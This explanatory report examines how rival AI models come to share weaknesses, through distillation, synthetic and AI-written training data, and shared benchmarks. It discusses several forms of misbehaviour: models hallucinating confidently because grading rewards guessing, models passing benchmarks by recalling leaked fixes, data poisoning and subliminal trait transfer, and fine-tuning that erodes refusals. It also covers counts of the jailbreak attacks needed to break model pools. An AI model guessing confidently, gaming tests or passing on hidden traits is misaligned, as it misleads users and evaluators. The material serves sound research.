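The number of examples doesn't settle the matter either, since the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 were enough to be worth training on. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and architectures also explain the industry's progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

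TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* reports a study in which Kimi K3 reproduced passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning far more readily than the next closest model. One would expect this from a model trained on such passages, but it doesn't establish who collected them or how, because people also publish models' answers online.

Even if distillation has only a small effect on a model's ability, it could have a larger effect on its weaknesses. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents to give a model a backdoor, regardless of how much clean text it was also trained on. But those documents all taught the same odd behaviour, whereas a teacher model's ordinary mistakes are scattered across many subjects, so the result may not apply to them.

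### Which mistakes get through

A student model can inherit an error only if the teacher makes it when answering the distiller's prompts. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, so they could pass on a habit of writing insecure code but would be unlikely to pass on a wrong date for a battle.

Distillers often keep only the answers that pass a check, so the error is passed on only if the check misses it. A program can easily check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't easily check whether code is secure in ways the tests don't cover, or whether an explanation is misleading. Selection should therefore remove the mistakes that are easy to detect and leave the subtler ones, which would also be harder for a second model to catch.

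The distiller's prompts can also introduce weaknesses. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write evasive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. A student trained on those replies would learn an evasiveness that Claude doesn't normally have. Because this weakness would come from the prompts, another company distilling from Claude with different prompts wouldn't share it.

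In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers to test what imitation passes on. Human raters at first thought the student models were nearly as good as their teacher, but the students gained little on tests of knowledge and skill, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They copied ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. Distillation can therefore also add errors that the student and teacher don't share. The students were small by current standards, and later distillation using long chains of reasoning has worked much better.

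Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues also found, however, that their students picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and wrote less toxic text than before. Both claims could be right for different datasets. The student will learn to refuse if the distiller's prompts include requests that the teacher refuses and the distiller keeps those refusals, but a dataset of coding answers contains few refusals.

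Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards that the student already had. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless instruction data. Databricks employees wrote one of the datasets, Dolly, by hand, so the damage can occur without a teacher model. Before concluding that a group of students inherited a weakness from their teacher, researchers therefore have to rule out fine-tuning itself as the cause.

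### How many attacks it takes to break every model

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether models become easier to break as a group when they learn from the same teacher. The usual measures didn't suit their question. An average success rate treats each model separately, and transfer counts how many models one attack can break. They wanted to know how many different attacks an attacker would need for a whole pool of models. For a given harmful request, they define:

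systemic adversarial robustness = (fewest attacks that together break the chosen share of models) / (number of models)

Suppose there are four models. One attack breaks the first three, another breaks the third and fourth, and no attack breaks all four. An attacker needs two attacks to break them all, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If one attack broke all four, the score would be 0.25. Low scores mean the models' weaknesses overlap.

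Finding the smallest set of attacks is a version of the set cover problem, which takes too long to solve exactly for large cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore searched for an attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. The resulting count is an upper bound, because a better search might find attacks that break more models at once.

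They fine-tuned two pools of open models on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then fine-tuned the resulting students on answers attributed to Claude Opus. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed to break every model in the pool.

| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1's answers | After Claude's answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
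| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The number of attacks fell at every step. In the six-model pool, nearly all of the fall came with Claude's answers, and in the eight-model pool, most of it came with DeepSeek's. Whatever its cause, the fall matters to someone who runs several of these students side by side as a safeguard.

The study by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues doesn't show that the students inherited a weakness from their teachers, because it has no control group for the language models. It didn't include a matching pool fine-tuned on answers from a different teacher for each model, or on answers written by people. So the fall could come from the shared teacher, from training on the same prompts, or from the general damage that fine-tuning does to safeguards. Claude's answers also always came second, so their effect can't be separated from that of longer training.

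The scoring makes general damage look like shared weakness. When the search can't break enough of the models on a request, the request gets the maximum score. Suppose one attack breaks seven of eight models and nothing breaks the eighth, so the request counts as needing eight attacks. If fine-tuning then weakens only the eighth model, so that the same attack breaks it too, the count drops to one. A model that complies with the plain request also counts as broken without any attack, so a student that has stopped refusing makes its pool look easier to break.

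Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues partly answer this. In a third pool, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced the score for breaking 85 per cent of the models by 15.0 per cent, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3 per cent. They conclude that the group weakened faster than its members. But the two percentages are on different scales and can differ even if the models share no weaknesses. If an attacker tries random attacks on eight models, and each attack has a 20 per cent chance of breaking each model independently, breaking all eight takes 12.7 attacks on average. If the chance rises to 24 per cent, individual robustness falls by 5 per cent, from 80 to 76, but the average number of attacks falls by 18 per cent, to 10.4.

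Their experiment with image classifiers gives cleaner evidence. They took 20 classifiers of handwritten digits, with varied designs and training, and trained them all on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher. Breaking 85 per cent of the classifiers then took noticeably fewer attacks. Individually, the classifiers were about as robust as before, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. However, they had all trained on the same new images, and those images, rather than the teacher's labels, may have made them alike. Using 20 different teachers to label the same images would have distinguished the two effects.

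The language-model results have other limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the original models in the six-model pool as base models without safety training, so these had few safeguards to lose. Fine-tuning may have made them easier to "break" by teaching them to answer requests properly at all. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the second teacher was Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and whether the researchers used 25 or 100 harmful requests. Finally, the pools contained only students. If the students inherited their weaknesses, attacks that break them should also work on DeepSeek-R1 or Claude, but the researchers didn't report testing this.

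The missing experiment would be cheap by the standards of the field. A researcher could take eight open models with safety training and fine-tune three sets of copies on the same prompts: one set with answers from a single teacher, one with answers from eight different teachers, and one with human-written answers. If it took clearly fewer attacks to break the whole single-teacher set than either of the others, while individual models in all three were equally robust, the shared teacher would be the likely cause.

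### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Everything so far assumes that a model passes on a weakness through answers that display it, so a careful distiller could at least look for it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe an exception in *Subliminal Learning*.

The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano in its instructions that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers generated without the owl instruction had no such effect. The same method worked with other animals, and with short programs and step-by-step maths solutions in place of numbers.

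Cloud and colleagues also tested a trait that matters more. They trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it write lists of numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A distiller who read the remaining lists would have found nothing wrong with them, but students trained on them gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of ordinary questions. Students of a normal teacher almost never did.

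The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. If the lists had contained a hidden reference to owls that any model could learn, Qwen should have learned it too. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the only two different models that reliably passed traits to each other, and according to Cloud and colleagues, they started from the same weights.

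A theorem in the paper explains why the starting point matters. Suppose a small training step changes the starting model's weights by v, and the result is the teacher. For any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about J × v, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student begins from the same starting weights, so J × v is exactly what it lacks. If it takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by a positive multiple of Jᵀ × J × v, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Comparing the direction of this change with v gives:

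v · (Jᵀ × J × v) = |J × v|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on number lists pulls the student's weights in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for owls. If the student had started from different weights from the teacher's, its J would be different and the argument would fail.

The proof covers a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. It also assumes that training produced the teacher, whereas the teacher in the owl experiment got its preference from an instruction. Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits, and trained a student to imitate only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified more than half of real digits correctly,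 but only if it had the teacher's starting weights.

Later research found the effect fragile in some respects. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) traced much of it to a small number of "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the loss, or making small changes such as rewording the prompts, mostly stopped the student from picking up the preference.

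The requirement for a shared start may be less strict than it first seemed. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues replaced the number lists with ordinary written answers. They gave a teacher a hidden liking for something, such as a country or a politician, and filtered out the answers that referred to it. Students from other model families, including GPT-4.1, still picked up the liking. The mechanism may be different here, because ordinary prose can contain faint hints, in its tone or choice of examples, that any model could learn from and a filter would miss. Lists of numbers have very little room for such hints. The distinction hardly matters to a distiller, because inspecting the data fails to catch the trait in both cases.

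Rival frontier developers start their training runs from their own random weights, so the version of the effect that needs a shared start is unlikely to connect their models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model, which suggests that it also began from fresh weights. If so, this version shouldn't connect Astra even to the older OpenAI models that wrote some of its synthetic data. It is a more serious concern for the many people who adapt the same open model and train on each other's outputs. The kind of transfer that Draganov and colleagues describe could occur between rivals, since it travels in ordinary answers like the millions that the alleged campaigns collected. But they deliberately gave their teacher models a strong preference, and nobody has shown that a frontier model's accidental weaknesses pass to a rival this way.

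## Synthetic training data and AI-written web pages

A developer can train on a rival's outputs without meaning to copy the rival's model. Synthetic data gets into training in three ways. A company may generate a dataset with its own model and keep it private. Someone may publish a dataset generated by one model, and many developers may download it. Or people may post a chatbot's writing online, usually unlabeled, where crawlers collect it along with everything else.

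### Data that a company generates for itself

Private synthetic data often begins with a model writing tasks. A model then attempts them, a program or another model checks the attempts, and the developer trains on the ones that pass. Kimi Team (2025), the group at Moonshot AI that built the open model Kimi K2, describes a large-scale pipeline that generated examples of agents carrying out tasks. The team then trained K2 in both real and synthetic environments. OpenAI similarly used its older models to write training data for GPT-6 Astra.

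Training data that a company generates with its own models passes habits down within that company, so it can't make two rivals alike by itself. But it can preserve an inherited error. If an older model learned a false date from the web, it could repeat that date in its successor's training data even after the developer removed the pages containing it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites research in which student models inherited their teachers' lack of variety and amplified it.

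### Public datasets written by GPT models

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that they had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They started from 175 tasks written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate the rest, for less than 500 dollars. Anyone could download the examples, and volunteers who later cleaned them estimated that about 80 per cent of the maths problems had wrong answers. A model trained on the original examples could learn those wrong answers even if its developer had never used an OpenAI model.

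Larger datasets followed, including UltraChat, in which ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversations. For UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, researchers used a pool of models to generate four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 score them. Hugging Face trained its Zephyr model on both datasets. Later in 2023, the data company Argilla noticed that a coding error had turned some of GPT-4's scores of 1 out of 10 into 10s. Developers who trained on the top-scored answers had therefore been rewarding some of the worst ones. Zephyr still did well on the chat tests of the time, so the bad scores may have done little harm.

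OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models, which made these datasets awkward for companies to use. Open models gave companies an alternative. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allowed developers to train other models on its outputs, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation. Llama 3.1 generated the solutions in OpenMathInstruct 2, and the public OpenThoughts dataset contains R1's reasoning. For Olmo 3's preference pairs, the Allen Institute took the better answers from a large Qwen model and the worse ones from a small Qwen model. Models from different developers may now share the mistakes of a few open models instead of OpenAI's.

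### Web text rewritten for pretraining

Models also rewrite human text for pretraining. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues used an open model from Mistral to turn pages from C4 into other styles, such as encyclopedia entries or questions and answers. Models trained on a mix of originals and rewrites learned about three times faster. NVIDIA then applied the idea on a much larger scale in its Nemotron-CC dataset, where models wrote about 1.9 trillion of the roughly 6.3 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used models to rewrite low-quality pages as clean prose and to turn high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers.

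Rewriting could help an error spread. Suppose a badly spelled forum post gives the wrong year for a battle. A quality filter might have dropped the post, but would probably keep an encyclopedia-style version of it. The rewriting model is told to preserve the content, so the wrong year stays while the signs of a careless author disappear. Several rewrites of one page can also get past deduplication. Any mistakes the rewriting model adds also reach everyone who uses the dataset.

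Models can even influence which human-written pages developers keep for training. The quality filter in DataComp-LM was trained to recognize good text partly from examples in OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of answers written mostly by GPT-4. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu was trained on a Llama 3 model's ratings of web pages. If GPT-4's answers or the Llama 3 model's ratings consistently missed something that makes a page useful, the omission could affect the training data of developers who never trained on text from either model.

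### Kimi K2.5 and Inkling

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, had used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models to train its first model, Inkling. In its announcement of 15 July, the company confirmed that it began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5", but it didn't name the others. This step took a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning.

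Thinking Machines Lab's formal disclosures leave out its connection to Moonshot. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions only data that was "synthetically generated or augmented", and its *Training Data Documentation* counts synthetic data as internally generated. Neither names an outside model. An outsider who relied on documents like these would miss the connection, and could miss similar ones between other companies.

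Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, so it doesn't have K2.5's weights. It is less clear how much of K2.5's behaviour it kept. The early fine-tuning shaped the model that reinforcement learning started from, so its influence could be larger than its share of the computing power. But reinforcement learning clearly changed some of Inkling's behaviour. Its written reasoning became terser and dropped much of its grammar, although nothing in the training rewarded this directly.

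The two models' safety scores also differ. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling scored 78.0 per cent and K2.5 scored 54.1 per cent on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a test of whether models refuse requests related to weapons and violence. So Inkling didn't inherit all of K2.5's readiness to comply. But K2.5 could also fail on every request that Inkling fails on, and the total scores don't show whether it does. The model card says that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and describes this as typical of open-weight models. Because the weakness is so common, finding it in Inkling is poor evidence that it came from K2.5.

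Jiang and colleagues warn that leading models often answer open-ended requests so similarly that mixing several teachers adds less variety than developers assume, though it might dilute any one model's quirks. Inkling-Small, a smaller relative of Inkling, may in turn pass the shared habits on, since Thinking Machines suggests using it to generate synthetic data for other models.

### How much of the web AI now writes

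A model's writing can reach rival models through web pages, even if nobody publishes it as a dataset. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots through a detector from the company Pangram. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 per cent of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. That snapshot included many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 per cent.

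Other estimates of how much new online material is wholly or partly AI-written range from about a third to three-quarters. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of websites from the Internet Archive. Two search-marketing companies have also published figures. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers articles, and Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) covers new pages generally.

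| Study | What it sampled | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | Web pages of any age | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| The same study | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Newly published websites | AI-generated or AI-assisted text | About 35% |
| Graphite, early 2026 | New articles and list articles | Mostly AI-written text | 50% |
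| Ahrefs, April 2025 | New pages | Any AI-generated content | 74% |

Known detector errors explain little of this range. The Pew Research Center, where Bestvater works, reports in its methodology that the detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT. Those were probably mistakes, and correcting for them would lower the July figure from 10 to about 9 per cent. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, which wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT and, on average, missed between 0.1 and 2 per cent of test articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Graphite's earlier study used one detector, which had a false positive rate of 4.2 per cent according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), but its estimates were only 3.3 percentage points higher. Graphite didn't test the detectors on AI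 drafts that people had rewritten, so errors on these could be larger.

The choice of pages and the definition of AI writing matter much more. Ahrefs counts a page with one AI-written paragraph, but Graphite usually does not. Companies seeking search traffic also often publish articles, while only about 1 per cent of pages on .edu and .gov sites showed signs of AI writing in early 2026. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the pages in the Pew samples had a publication date, so the 35 per cent figure may not hold for undated pages.

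Graphite found that the share of new articles written mostly by AI had levelled off since early 2025, while Bestvater and colleagues found that the share of all pages with signs of AI writing was still rising. Both can be true because, if half of new articles come from AI every year, AI's share of all pages keeps growing as new pages are added to the old ones.

A developer could try to filter out AI text, but detectors disagree about individual pages. The Pew Research Center compared two of Pangram's detectors on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96 per cent, mostly pages that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. If the detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, these figures imply that when one flagged a page, the other did so only about 63 per cent of the time.

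AI-written pages may contribute to common weaknesses more by being similar to each other than by being inaccurate. Dolezal and colleagues had people fact-check claims from monthly samples of websites and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false claims. But AI-written or AI-assisted websites were 33 per cent more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were. Suppose 100 pages by people contain ten different mistakes, and 100 AI-written pages contain the same mistake ten times. The error rate is the same, but a model trained on the AI-written pages is much more likely to learn the repeated mistake. The fact-check didn't measure this kind of repetition.

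Even filtering out every AI-written page wouldn't remove all of a model's influence from training data. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which using AI made people's own writing or ideas more alike. Some of a model's habits will therefore reach later models through pages that people wrote themselves.

### When models train on each other's output

*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) studies this exchange in theory and in small experiments. In its setup, several companies start with shared public data and their own private data. At every update, each company trains on a mix of its original data and new text written by all the companies' models.

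A simple case of their theory shows how training on each other's output draws models together. Suppose two models estimate the same quantity, and their own real data lead one to 10 and the other to 20. Each update gives half the weight to a model's real data and half to the average of both models' latest outputs, which is 15. The estimates become 12.5 and 17.5. Their average is still 15, so later updates leave them there, apart from random error. In general, if generated text has weight α, the gap between the models shrinks to (1 − α) times its original size. Both models have improved if the true value is 15, but if it is 10, the first has picked up part of the second's error.

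Exchanging outputs can also fill gaps in a model's data. Vu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model with no data on part of a problem can still reach an unbiased answer, because other models' outputs carry information from their private data.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights each were fine-tuned on text from books and on private data, which was science questions for one copy and school maths problems for the other. The table shows how loss and similarity changed over 15 updates. Loss measures prediction error, and similarity compares embeddings of the two models' outputs.

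| | No generated text | Half generated text | Only generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Maths model's loss on maths | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on maths | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Maths model's loss on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Similarity on science | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
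| Similarity on maths | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| Similarity on books | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.58 |

When half the training text was generated, each model got much better at the other's subject and lost almost nothing on its own. The models also became more alike in both subjects, partly because two models that have both learned some science will give more similar answers about science. Higher similarity therefore doesn't mean that they share more mistakes. Similarity on the books rose even without any exchange, which fits the idea that common data can make models more alike.

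The experiment's conditions favored exchange between models more than the web's do. Vu and colleagues prompted each model with questions from that model's own private dataset, so the generated text stayed close to what the other model lacked. People who publish chatbot answers have no reason to choose their questions that way. The two models also started from the same weights, unlike models from rival companies. All new text in the updates came from models, while a real web crawl still brings in new human writing.

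The models in this experiment also contributed equally, while on the real web some chatbots have many more users than others. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) allows for unequal influence by treating the models as a network with weighted links, including links from a model to itself. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) examines the case where one model supplies most of the text, and finds that this model affects how fast the others change more than where they end up.

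### Model collapse

Models growing more alike is different from model collapse, in which quality or variety degrades over generations of training on generated text. Collapse can happen to a single model without any text from other models. Rare material disappears first. If one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and a model writes 1,000 new documents that each have the same chance of mentioning it, there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact, and neither can later models in the same chain.

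Two models could become less alike as each loses variety in this way, for example if one ended up writing only about rivers and the other only about weavers. They could also become more alike while both kept improving, as in the experiment with science and maths.

In early demonstrations of collapse, researchers replaced all the original data at every generation. Companies have little reason to do this, since they can keep their old crawls. Later studies summarised in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* found that adding generated text to the original data, rather than replacing it, avoids collapse. Training each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data leads to a slow decline. In the experiment by Vu and colleagues, the maths model's loss on maths rose sharply only when all the training text was generated.

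Having several models may slow collapse. One study in the same summary divided a fixed body of text among models, trained each on its own part, and found that collapse came faster when the text was divided among fewer models. Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether collapse persists across many different models. Even without collapse, models could share weaknesses. They could remain fluent, accurate and varied on most subjects while all repeating one false claim from the same AI-written pages.

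### Models that give another model's name

A model's answers sometimes suggest where its training data came from. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a user's request, citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that the company had accidentally picked some up in its training data. Around the same time, when users asked Google's Gemini Pro in Chinese what it was, it answered that it was Baidu's chatbot. A year later, DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers that one researcher collected.

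A model can give another chatbot's name without having been distilled from it. It has no direct knowledge of who trained it, so when someone asks for its name, it produces a likely continuation. Since late 2022, many web pages have shown a chatbot answering that question with "ChatGPT". Developers usually teach a model its own name in post-training or state it in hidden instructions. If that training is weak or the instructions are missing, the model may give the more common name instead. Google had little obvious reason to copy Baidu's chatbot, so Gemini more likely picked up that chatbot's name from Chinese web text.

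A public instruction dataset could have the same effect if nobody removed the original model's name from it. Some explanations don't involve training. The user may have mentioned ChatGPT earlier in the conversation, or a website that resells access may have sent the question to a different model from the one it advertised.

A model that calls itself by a rival's name is therefore only weak evidence of deliberate copying. If 60 per cent of models distilled from ChatGPT would call themselves ChatGPT in a test, and so would 40 per cent of models that had only seen its answers on the web, then a model that gave the name would be 60 per cent likely to have been distilled, up from 50 per cent if the two histories were equally likely beforehand. A correct name is also weak evidence against copying, because a company that had copied a rival's answers on purpose could find and delete the rival's name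 with a simple search.

Testing the developer's released weights many times, in several languages and with no hidden instructions, would rule out resellers and stray context, but it wouldn't show whether the model learned a name through distillation or from web text. Unusual mistakes are better evidence than names, especially mistakes that appear in one dataset and almost nowhere else. For example, if a model exactly reproduced many of Alpaca's wrong maths answers, it would be unlikely to have learned them from ordinary web pages unless those pages had copied the dataset.

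Grok's refusal is more relevant to common weaknesses than the other two cases because Grok applied another company's rule about what to refuse, while Gemini and DeepSeek only got a name wrong. If a model can learn when to refuse from a rival chatbot's published answers, it might also learn when to comply, but we can't tell from a single refusal how often either happens.

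## Shared benchmarks, graders and preference data

Rival developers test their models on many of the same public benchmarks, and the people and programs that grade the answers often apply similar standards. This can leave the models with a common fault even if the companies share little else. Benchmark questions and answers can leak into everyone's training data, which researchers call contamination. Models can also share faults without having any training text in common. A scoring rule can reward a bad habit, so that every developer who aims for a high score encourages it, and a fault that no widely used test measures can survive in every model.

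### Benchmark answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The fix is counted as correct if it passes a set of tests the model isn't shown. Developers routinely quoted scores on the benchmark when they announced new models.

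OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been trained on some of the problems. An early clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

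To check rivals' models as well, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix and varied its prompts to draw out details. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from another problem's code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix from the problem's ID alone.

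OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so it isn't clear whether one company's model had seen more than another's. The models could also have seen the fixes without training on the benchmark itself, because the fixes are part of the public history of popular projects. Either way, a model can pass by remembering the fix. Such leakage tends to hide a common weakness, since three models may look equally good at fixing software and then all struggle with a new problem.

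Some of the hidden tests were also wrong. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test requires a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three that the original programmer fixed together. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

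The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. If models could pass everything except those, they would score at most about 84 per cent. The best score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9 per cent. Developers competing for the last few points would have been favouring models that remembered the original fixes. Faulty tests, like mistakes in an answer key, can also make models appear to share a weakness.

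OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. It withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher put the figure at 27.4 per cent, and human engineers at 34.1 per cent.

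In eight months, frontier models went from passing 23.3 per cent of the tasks to passing 80.3 per cent. Even on the lower estimate of how many tasks are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. This can happen because some tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. If developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, they may all end up with models that stop before the job is done.

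### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading encourages hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

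p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth 0. Guessing pays however unlikely the answer is. A penalty of L points for a wrong answer changes the expected score to:

p − (1 − p) × L

A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 − 0.9 × L on average, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This falls below zero once the penalty exceeds 1/9 of a point, and with a penalty of one point the guess loses 0.8 points on average. An examiner who wants answering to be worthwhile only when the model is more than t confident sets L = t / (1 − t). That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent.

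Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer containing a hallucination. Some benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and it may mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

The scoring on these benchmarks matters even if a developer doesn't train on them. Suppose two versions of a model can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, the first answers "I don't know" and scores 60. The second guesses and gets four right, so it scores 64 while giving 36 false answers. A developer who chooses the version with the higher score will release the one that guesses. A rival with entirely different training data would make the same choice if it used the same benchmark.

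Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, although o4-mini got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Models can share a habit of guessing without making the same guesses. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Counting matching wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did, would miss this shared weakness, while counting the questions that models jointly get wrong would catch it. Different wrong answers are also less dangerous than matching ones to someone who compares several models, because the disagreement shows that at least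 some of the answers are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts, so it must see the date often enough in training to learn it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This would happen to any developer's model, so it is a case of convergence. In their account, grading explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but don't directly cause hallucinations.

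### Telling models what a wrong answer costs

If grading encourages guessing, developers should have little reason to adopt a method that reduces guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested this in 2026 with four frontier models on SimpleQA. In the version with a check, each model answered every question twice, compared its answers and gave no answer if they were inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about two points.

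| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

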